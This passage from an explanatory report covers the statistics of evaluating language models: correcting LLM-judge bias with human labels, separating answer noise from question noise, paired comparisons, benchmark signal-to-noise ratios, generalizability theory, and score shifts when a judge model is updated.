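Because the labelled answers are a random sample, the judge's average should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. The two terms with λ therefore cancel on average and leave the human average. This works for any fixed λ and any judge, even one that is harsh, lenient or scores on a different scale from the humans.

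The choice of λ affects only how much the estimate varies. At λ = 0, the team ignores the judge, and at λ = 1, it uses the original method. The best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{covariance of human and judge labels}}{(1 + n/N) \times \text{variance of judge labels}}$$

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones. Here it is 0.36. The table shows what each method would give for the example.

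| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 500 answers | 34% | 29.8% to 38.2% |
| Physicians alone, 200 answers | 20% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | 10.4% to 29.6% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 20% | 13.1% to 26.9% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.36 | 20% | 15.2% to 24.8% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. With λ = 1, the judge's noise makes the result less precise than the physicians' labels alone. With the best weight, the interval is as narrow as one from about 267 physician labels. A poor judge therefore makes the result less precise than a better judge would, but does not bias it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also explains.

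This protection depends on how the team chooses and uses the labelled answers. If physicians label only the answers that look worrying, the judge's average will differ between the two groups and the terms won't cancel. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against improving the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the labelled answers, because the judge would do better on those answers than on the rest and the correction would be too small. Teams that choose each new comparison based on earlier votes need a different version of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

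### How many human labels a scorer saves

How much a scorer helps depends on the correlation, ρ, between its scores and the human ones. If unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the scorer reduces the number of human labels needed for the same precision by a fraction of about ρ². In the example, ρ is 0.59, so the judge could reduce the number of labels by up to 35%.

Gao and colleagues turn this into a way to rank translation metrics. For each pair of systems, they compute the difference in human score and the difference in metric score on each text, then square the correlation between the two sets of differences. The average of these squared correlations over all pairs is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR), the approximate share of human labels that the metric saves. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 for every pair has a PPSR of 0.36, so 64 labelled texts with the metric are about as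 informative as 100 without it.

Because PPSR squares the correlation, a metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can save labels too. At a correlation of −0.6, the best λ is negative, which reverses the metric's scores, and the saving is again 36%. A high PPSR therefore doesn't mean that the metric agrees with people or should be used by itself.

Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without, estimated the differences between systems, and compared these estimates with the differences in the full human data. Intervals from the LLM-based metric GEMBA alone contained the full-data difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals using the same metric contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from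 human scores alone.

PPSR also separated metrics better than soft pairwise accuracy. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the two metrics in a pair differed significantly in 412 of 465 pairs under PPSR, compared with 306 under soft pairwise accuracy. PPSR's rankings were closest to those of item-level measures such as PDP, because it also depends on how well a metric scores individual texts.

The experiments also suggest that people should rate both systems' translations of the same texts, because rating different texts increased the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Simulations showed that the usual significance test can find too many false differences when there are few labels, because it relies on a normal approximation and a noisy estimate of the variance. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which randomly reverses the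 signs of the differences, as a more reliable alternative.

PPSR assumes many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones. For smaller studies, Arawjo gives the number of labels that a corrected result is worth:

$$\text{effective labels} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

Here N_all includes both labelled and unlabelled outputs. With 30 labels, 300 outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47, equivalent to having 17 more labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is usually worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and not worth using below 0.2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition in a comparison.

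Percentage agreement is a poor guide to these savings. In the earlier kappa example, the judge agreed with a physician on 84% of the answers, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.11, so the judge would save about 1% of the human labels.

### The limit on label savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

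Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation (ρ²) between its grades and the correct grades is then 0.44. The maximum gain is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), so 100 human labels combined with the judge's grades are at most as informative as 180 labels alone. If some of the judge's 10 mistakes are missed wrong answers instead, the correlation is lower. In general, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge makes as many mistakes as the model.

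The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, human labels on a random sample, and a correction that uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. That last condition is reasonable when a judge has to solve a problem to grade it. It fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and the judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by more. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model could reduce that number by up to a factor of four.

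In safety tests, the model's score is the share of its answers that are safe, so the limit can apply even if the judge is much more capable than the model. If a chatbot gives unsafe advice 1% of the time and the judge mislabels 3% of its answers, the judge can save at most about 24% of the human labels. The safer the chatbot, the more accurate a judge has to be to replace many human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the maximum gain on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the gain stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the gain, but it stayed below two for the strongest models. Dividing the questions into groups before sampling, another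 possible way around the limit, rarely produced a gain above two.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Since human labels are expensive, a team might reuse its 200 labels for the next chatbot. This can work if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the new chatbot's true unsafe rate is 10%, so the judge labels 27% of its answers unsafe. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 10%, which is right. The prediction-powered correction with λ = 1 subtracts the old gap of 14 points and gives 13%, which is too high because the gap between judge and physicians depends on how many answers are unsafe. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Rogan-Gladen also lets a team include extra unsafe answers in its labelled set.

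Often, though, a judge's errors depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a third chatbot also has a true unsafe rate of 20%, but it writes more gently, so the judge clears 90% of its safe answers instead of 80%. The judge now flags 26% of this chatbot's answers as unsafe. With the old error rates, Rogan-Gladen gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 8.6%, less than half the true rate. The correction widens the apparent gap between this chatbot and the equally unsafe original from 8 points to 11.4, because dividing by J magnifies the error.

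*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a more extreme case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler compared the results with the known correct answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
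|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it made a wrong result worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the result looked conclusive. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

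The prediction-powered method found the right winner but overstated the difference, and most of its intervals missed the true value. These errors are consistent with the proof that the method is unbiased, because the proof concerns the average over many random samples. When a judge is this poor, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. The overstated difference and the missed intervals probably come from the same labelled questions, so a single unrepresentative sample could explain both.

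Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't make it safe to do so. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet correcting with shared error rates still made Gemma 3 look 6 to 9 points worse when the two models were almost equal.

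J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes cancel. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and specificity rises from 80% to 90%, J stays at 0.7. But if 20% of a chatbot's answers are truly unsafe, the judge would report 24%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 5.7%. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Error rates can also vary within one model's answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version of its correction that estimates them separately for different kinds of output.

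The safest approach is to collect a random sample of human labels for each model or group in the comparison. Arawjo shows why with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average score from six LLM judges agreed with trained raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, a level researchers commonly call substantial. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low, on a five-point scale.

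A prediction-powered test with 30 human labels per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labels, the corrected tests produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests gave the most false findings when the judge and humans agreed closely, at around 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures of agreement. This is probably because even a small bias can look statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

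## Repeating the test to find how much of a score is chance

The medical team's result would depend partly on chance even if the scorer were perfect. The 10% would probably change if the chatbot answered the same 500 questions again, which is answer noise. It would also change if the team had written 500 other questions of the same kind, which is question noise. Repeating the test with the same questions directly shows only the answer noise.

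### How much scores change between identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software faults with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that beats an old one by 2 percentage points in a single run may therefore be no better.

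Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a model's choice of words. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

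Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested coding agents on 32 web applications and ran the Claude and GPT models three times each. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs, 25 times the gap between the two models' grades. Claude Fable 5's grades varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

An average also doesn't show how many tasks have results that vary between attempts. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its result varied on about 37% of tasks. For safety, the chance of at least one failure may matter more than the average. If each of the medical team's questions has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe answer, about 41% of them will get at least one in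 five attempts. If 10% of the questions always get an unsafe answer and the rest never do, only that 10% will. A single run would find about 10% of answers unsafe in both cases.

### Separating answer noise from question noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise with the law of total variance:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{variance of the questions' expected scores}}_{\text{question noise}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance of the answers to one question}}_{\text{answer noise}}$$

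Miller (2024) had already applied this formula to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Wang added measurements of both parts on real benchmarks.

If each of 500 medical questions has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe answer, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and all of it is answer noise. The total is also 0.09 if 50 of the questions always get an unsafe answer and the rest never do, but then all of it is question noise. A single run has a standard error of 1.3 points in both cases. Averaging ten runs would reduce it to 0.4 points in the first case and would not reduce it in the second.

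Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so two thirds of the variance is answer noise. Collecting two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Researchers who report only the spread between runs leave out question noise. Wang considers this appropriate only when the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not necessarily on other software faults. For example, one agent solved 31.4% of the tasks, which gives a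 total standard error of 2.1 points. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.0 points, so about 1.8 points of question noise would remain however many times researchers repeated the test.

Question noise is larger when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the groups, but 0.44 points when treating every question as independent. Wang's measurements don't include this correction.

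Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, this time on a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, the model would always choose its more likely answer, so the answer noise would disappear. But the model would then get each question either always right or always wrong, which would triple the question variance. The total variance would stay the same, and averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce it. The temperature can also change the score. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

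### Paired comparison

When two models answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels out of the difference between their scores. Suppose chatbot A gives unsafe answers to 50 of the team's 500 questions and chatbot B to 40. If the team treats the two rates as separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily be chance.

A paired comparison looks at the results question by question. Suppose 36 questions get an unsafe answer from both chatbots, 14 only from A and 4 only from B. If the chatbots were equally safe, the 18 questions on which they differ should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. The same two rates are now fairly good evidence that B is safer. Pairing would help much less if the chatbots failed on mostly different questions, as the general formula shows:

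$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is large when the models find the same questions difficult. Averaging several answers per question then reduces the answer noise that pairing leaves behind. Wang illustrates both steps with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
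|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column is the smallest observed difference that would count as statistically significant. An experiment can reliably detect only a larger true difference. If the true difference were exactly 11 points, about half of unpaired experiments would observe a smaller one. Miller therefore uses the minimum detectable effect, the true difference that an experiment would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For the unpaired comparison in the table, it is about 15 points. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect of a paired comparison from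 13.2 to 7.5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,000 questions even without answer noise.

These calculations assume that average scores follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that this assumption usually makes error bars far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. HumanEval is in that range, so the 2–4 points may be too low.

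A leaderboard also involves many comparisons at once, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these tests, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How noisy benchmarks usually are

Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most benchmarks have a predictable level of total noise. For two models of similar accuracy p on N questions, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

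$$\text{SE}(A - B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This lets readers check a published result without access to the individual answers. On SWE-bench Verified, two agents that solve about 70% of the 500 tasks need to differ by about 4 points. Wang's website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, lists the standard errors for many benchmarks.

Wang explains the pattern with a beta distribution, under which a given model answers many questions either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. In this theory, half of a model's variance is question noise and half is answer noise. If the same questions are difficult for two models, the question noise cancels in the difference between their scores, and their two halves of answer noise add up to the variance of a single model. The rule fails in some cases, such as multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing.

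Wang also found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Developers can therefore often detect much smaller differences by collecting more answers to their existing questions. Which source of noise is larger depends on the temperature, though. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

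The gain can be especially large for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and tested both on SWE-bench Verified as training continued. One run scored higher throughout, but every comparison used the same 500 tasks, so the consistent lead did not account for question noise. Wang then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference. In the unpaired version, the run that had trailed scored higher in many of the draws. The paired version gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that it is real.

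Question noise was about a sixth of answer noise in this experiment, so the graph was a fair guide. Two models with the same starting point are unusually similar, and less closely related models would probably gain less from averaging.

Wang tested only benchmarks with correct answers, so it is unclear whether answer noise also dominates in safety tests. The model with the higher average also isn't always more useful. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but if a program can check the answers and allow unlimited attempts, the first will eventually solve every problem.

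### Signal-to-noise ratio

A benchmark with low noise is of little use if all models get nearly the same score on it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues studied this problem in *Signal and Noise* (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, where researchers often have to choose training data for a large model by testing the options on small models. They used 30 benchmarks and 375 models (the paper's introduction gives 465).

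Signal here is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If small models score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, the signal is 10/45 = 0.22. If the standard deviation of a model's score is 0.9 points, the noise is 0.9/45 = 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

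This noise differs from Wang's answer noise because the model itself changes between checkpoints. The researchers chose it because measuring it takes little compute. It also correlated strongly across benchmarks with the variation from retraining models with different random starting values (R² = 0.82) or a different order of training data (R² = 0.86).

To test whether the ratio is useful, they used models trained on 25 datasets to calculate decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted which benchmarks had high decision accuracy, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. That figure may be slightly too high, because they considered about 20 other measures of spread and the one they used for signal gave the highest correlation. That measure also depends entirely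 on the two most extreme models, so one broken model could give a poor benchmark a high signal.

Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways to improve benchmarks:

1. They kept only the subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. Using 16 subjects from MMLU raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and using 6 from AutoBencher raised it by 5 points.
2. They averaged scores over a model's last checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks, but the change was below one point on most individual benchmarks they list, and some got worse.
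3. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. Decision accuracy rose on 90% of benchmarks.

The switch to bits per byte had by far the largest effect on mathematics and coding, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
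|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Small models solve so few mathematics problems that ranking them by correct answers is close to guessing. Bits per byte can still show which of two failing models gave the correct answers more probability. But decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same measure, so the 90.0% means that small models' results predict which large model will give the correct answers more probability. That model may not be the one that solves more problems.

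Keeping only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects also makes it a narrower test of knowledge. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But this is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7.

Signal-to-noise ratios from different papers may not be comparable. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, selected Portuguese benchmarks using the average score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. Steady improvement during training raises that standard deviation, so it can count as noise. This may be why some of their harder benchmarks had low ratios even though scores rose consistently with training.

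### Adaptive item selection

Another way to reduce noise is to give each model the questions that reveal most about its ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school exams. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate each question's difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a model with ability θ,

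$$\text{chance of a correct answer} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If p is this chance, the question's information about the model's ability is a²p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. A question the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly is about a fifth as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 50% chance. After each question, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question left, until it has asked a set number. The result is the final ability estimate rather than the percentage correct.

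Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints from six models and six benchmarks. They measured noise by adding up the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing by its overall change, so a steady climb gives about 1. With 50 questions per benchmark, noise was 19.1 for the percentage correct on random questions, 15.7 for ability estimates from random questions and 6.5 for adaptive selection. Most of the improvement came from choosing questions adaptively. The method also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

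The researchers also report that 50 adaptive questions were less noisy than the full benchmarks, which had a noise level of 23.8. That comparison is less convincing, because 500 random questions had a noise level of only 10.2 by the same measure. The full benchmarks probably looked noisier because the measure becomes huge when a model barely improves overall during a training run, so a few such runs could dominate the average.

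Adaptive selection has drawbacks for comparing strong new models. If none of the 102 original models solved a question, the method can't estimate its difficulty, so the difficulty estimates need regular updates as models improve. Two models may also receive different questions, which rules out an ordinary paired comparison.

In *AgentLens* (2026), the same coding agent passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Removing those 16 would make its score almost perfectly stable, but it would also remove the cases where a slightly better or worse agent would be most likely to get a different result.

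### Errors that repeat

Repeating a test can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a judge's consistent bias or a wrong answer key. More runs narrow the confidence interval, but it is still centered on the wrong score.

The model's own mistakes can be consistent too. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls a coding agent's failures "reliable yet invalid" when the agent repeatedly submits a faulty solution with no sign of a problem. If the tests miss the fault, every run will count as a success.

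Statistical resampling has a similar limit, because it can only draw from the questions the team has written. If none of the 500 medical questions is about overdoses, no bootstrap sample will include a question about overdoses, and the standard error will not reflect the gap.

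## Changing prompts, judges and software to find where scores shift

To find an error that repeats in every run, such as a judge that is always too strict, the medical team has to use a different judge and see whether the unsafe rate changes. It can also vary the wording of the judge's instructions, the software and the computer that runs it. All of these could reasonably have been different, so a score that depends heavily on them is weak evidence about the chatbot.

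### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method for measuring how much each of these choices adds to the variation in scores. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* is a tutorial on applying it to LLM judges. Suppose the medical team wants to rate how dangerous each answer is, on a scale from 0 to 10. It would proceed as follows:

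1. The team chooses what to measure. Here it is the danger of each answer, so real differences between answers are the signal.
2. It lists the conditions that could have been otherwise: the judge model, the wording of the judge's instructions and the run.
3. It runs a pilot in which every judge rates every answer under every wording, at least twice.
4. It estimates a variance component for each condition and for their interactions.
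5. It uses the components to project how reliable other designs would be.

The components come from comparing averages. If one judge's average over all answers is 4 and another's is 6, the judges differ in severity. If one judge consistently rates answer 12 as more dangerous than answer 30 and another consistently does the opposite, that is an interaction between answers and judges. Differences between runs of the same combination are run noise. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that an interaction can't be separated from noise without repeated runs, so the pilot needs repeats even if they turn out to be a poor use of resources later.

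The components below are invented for illustration.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between answers | 6.0 |
| Severity of the judge | 1.0 |
| Judges ordering the answers differently | 1.5 |
| Severity of the wording | 0.2 |
| Wordings ordering the answers differently | 0.3 |
| Runs and everything else | 1.0 |

Dependability is the share of the variation in the final ratings that comes from real differences between answers. With J judges, W wordings and R runs of each combination, it is

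$$\text{dependability} = \frac{6.0}{6.0 + \dfrac{1.0 + 1.5}{J} + \dfrac{0.2 + 0.3}{W} + \dfrac{1.0}{J \times W \times R}}$$

| Design | Ratings per answer | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 wording, 1 run | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 judge, 1 wording, 11 runs | 11 | 0.66 |
| 1 judge, 2 wordings, 1 run | 2 | 0.65 |
| 2 judges, 1 wording, 1 run | 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 judges, 3 wordings, 1 run | 9 | 0.84 |

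Adding a second judge helps more than adding ten runs, because more runs shrink only the last term, while a second judge halves both that term and the much larger judge term.

The right figure also depends on what the team wants to claim. If it only wants to rank the answers, it doesn't matter how severe the judges and wordings are, because severity shifts all the scores together. Leaving severity out of the error raises the first design's figure from 0.60 to 0.68. If the team cares only about its own two judges, their differences from other judges also stop counting as error, and the figure for two judges rises from 0.73 to 0.87. The ratings are no better, but the claim is now only about how these two models rate answers, not how any competent judge would.

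A pilot with few judges can estimate the judge component only roughly. In the tutorial's simulated data, the estimate for differences in severity among three judge models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

### How much judges, wordings and runs matter

Messing applies the theory to a benchmark's average score. The items then become another condition that could have been different, and the main terms are

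$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \frac{\text{items}}{N} + \frac{\text{judges}}{M} + \frac{\text{wordings}}{V} + \frac{\text{items} \times \text{judges}}{N M} + \dots$$

for N items, M judges and V wordings. N does not appear in the judge and wording terms, which is why ordinary standard errors were far too small in two of Messing's applications. A bigger benchmark only narrows the interval around the result for one judge and one wording.

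Messing also tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the whole panel's average only 78% of the time, and less often as the sample grew. Messing used the panel's average as the standard, so this doesn't show that the average was right. Averaging over the panel also raised agreement with human votes, a separate standard, from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

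The clearest evidence that the judge matters most comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges labelled 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but wordings that affected some judges differently from others added 12.4%. Noise between runs was large for individual labels but accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

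Messing projected that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Going up to five wordings and eight runs of each combination would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much of the variance is judge-related, but the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of it when Messing left out any one judge.

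The pattern is different in pipelines without a judge. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget to ask more questions and, once the questions ran out, to try more prompt wordings.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) has better data on differences between judges. Twelve LLM judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays, including their topics, accounted for 60% of the variance in scores, differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%, disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and differences between runs for 7.8%. Putting these components into the dependability formula, without a term for wording, gives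 a dependability of 0.60 for a single score, 0.65 for eleven runs of one judge, and 0.75 for one run each of two judges.

But averaging over judges can't remove an error they share. Eleven of the twelve judges scored essays lower than the humans did, and the average of all twelve would be about 88 points below the human scores. The exact gap is uncertain because the human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, with no information about the raters. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the best LLM judge had a smaller error than the second rater on only one set, even after averaging three runs.

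Variation between judges and wordings also lets developers inflate their scores. If a developer submits 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best result, chance alone will raise that result by about two standard deviations of the pipeline's noise. Messing chose 27 because Meta reportedly tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. On the 4,676 comparisons, the expected gain was 56 points on the Arena's rating scale with one judge and one wording, and 32 points with the full panel.

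### When the model behind a judge changes

A team can also change its judge without meaning to, because providers update and retire their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
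| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its students' average would fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. A team also could not correct for the shifts in advance, because they follow no trend. Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter.

Choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores, as is usual, would not reveal differences of this size. The twelve judges' average scores spanned 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. When judges were updated, their agreement with people changed in four of the five cases, as measured by a version of kappa that is partly sensitive to severity. This was contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would be "silent", changing a judge's severity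 but not its agreement with people. Sunkavalli recorded the prediction before collecting the data, though no outside registry confirms the date.

Rescoring a fixed set of essays is a more efficient check. With 20 essays scored by both versions, a simple statistical test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Once a team knows about a shift, it can have the new version score 100 essays that people have already scored and correct for the average difference. In Sunkavalli's simulation, this removed the false 133-point decline.

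The correction did not make individual scores trustworthy. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite had failed 56% of all essays in the sample even though they passed by the human score. After the correction, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed.

Sunkavalli reached all the models through one hosted platform, so some of the shifts may come from the platform's software and not the models. Users of such a platform can't tell which caused a shift, and they may not be able to return to an earlier model to check. Access to Sonnet 4 ended partway through the study, when the provider classified it as a legacy model.

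### Rewording the judge's instructions

Most early evidence on prompt wording concerned the models being tested. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and concluded that much of the variation in scores came from how answers were scored. Programs that looked for an exact answer rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Scores varied less between templates when an LLM judge graded the answers.

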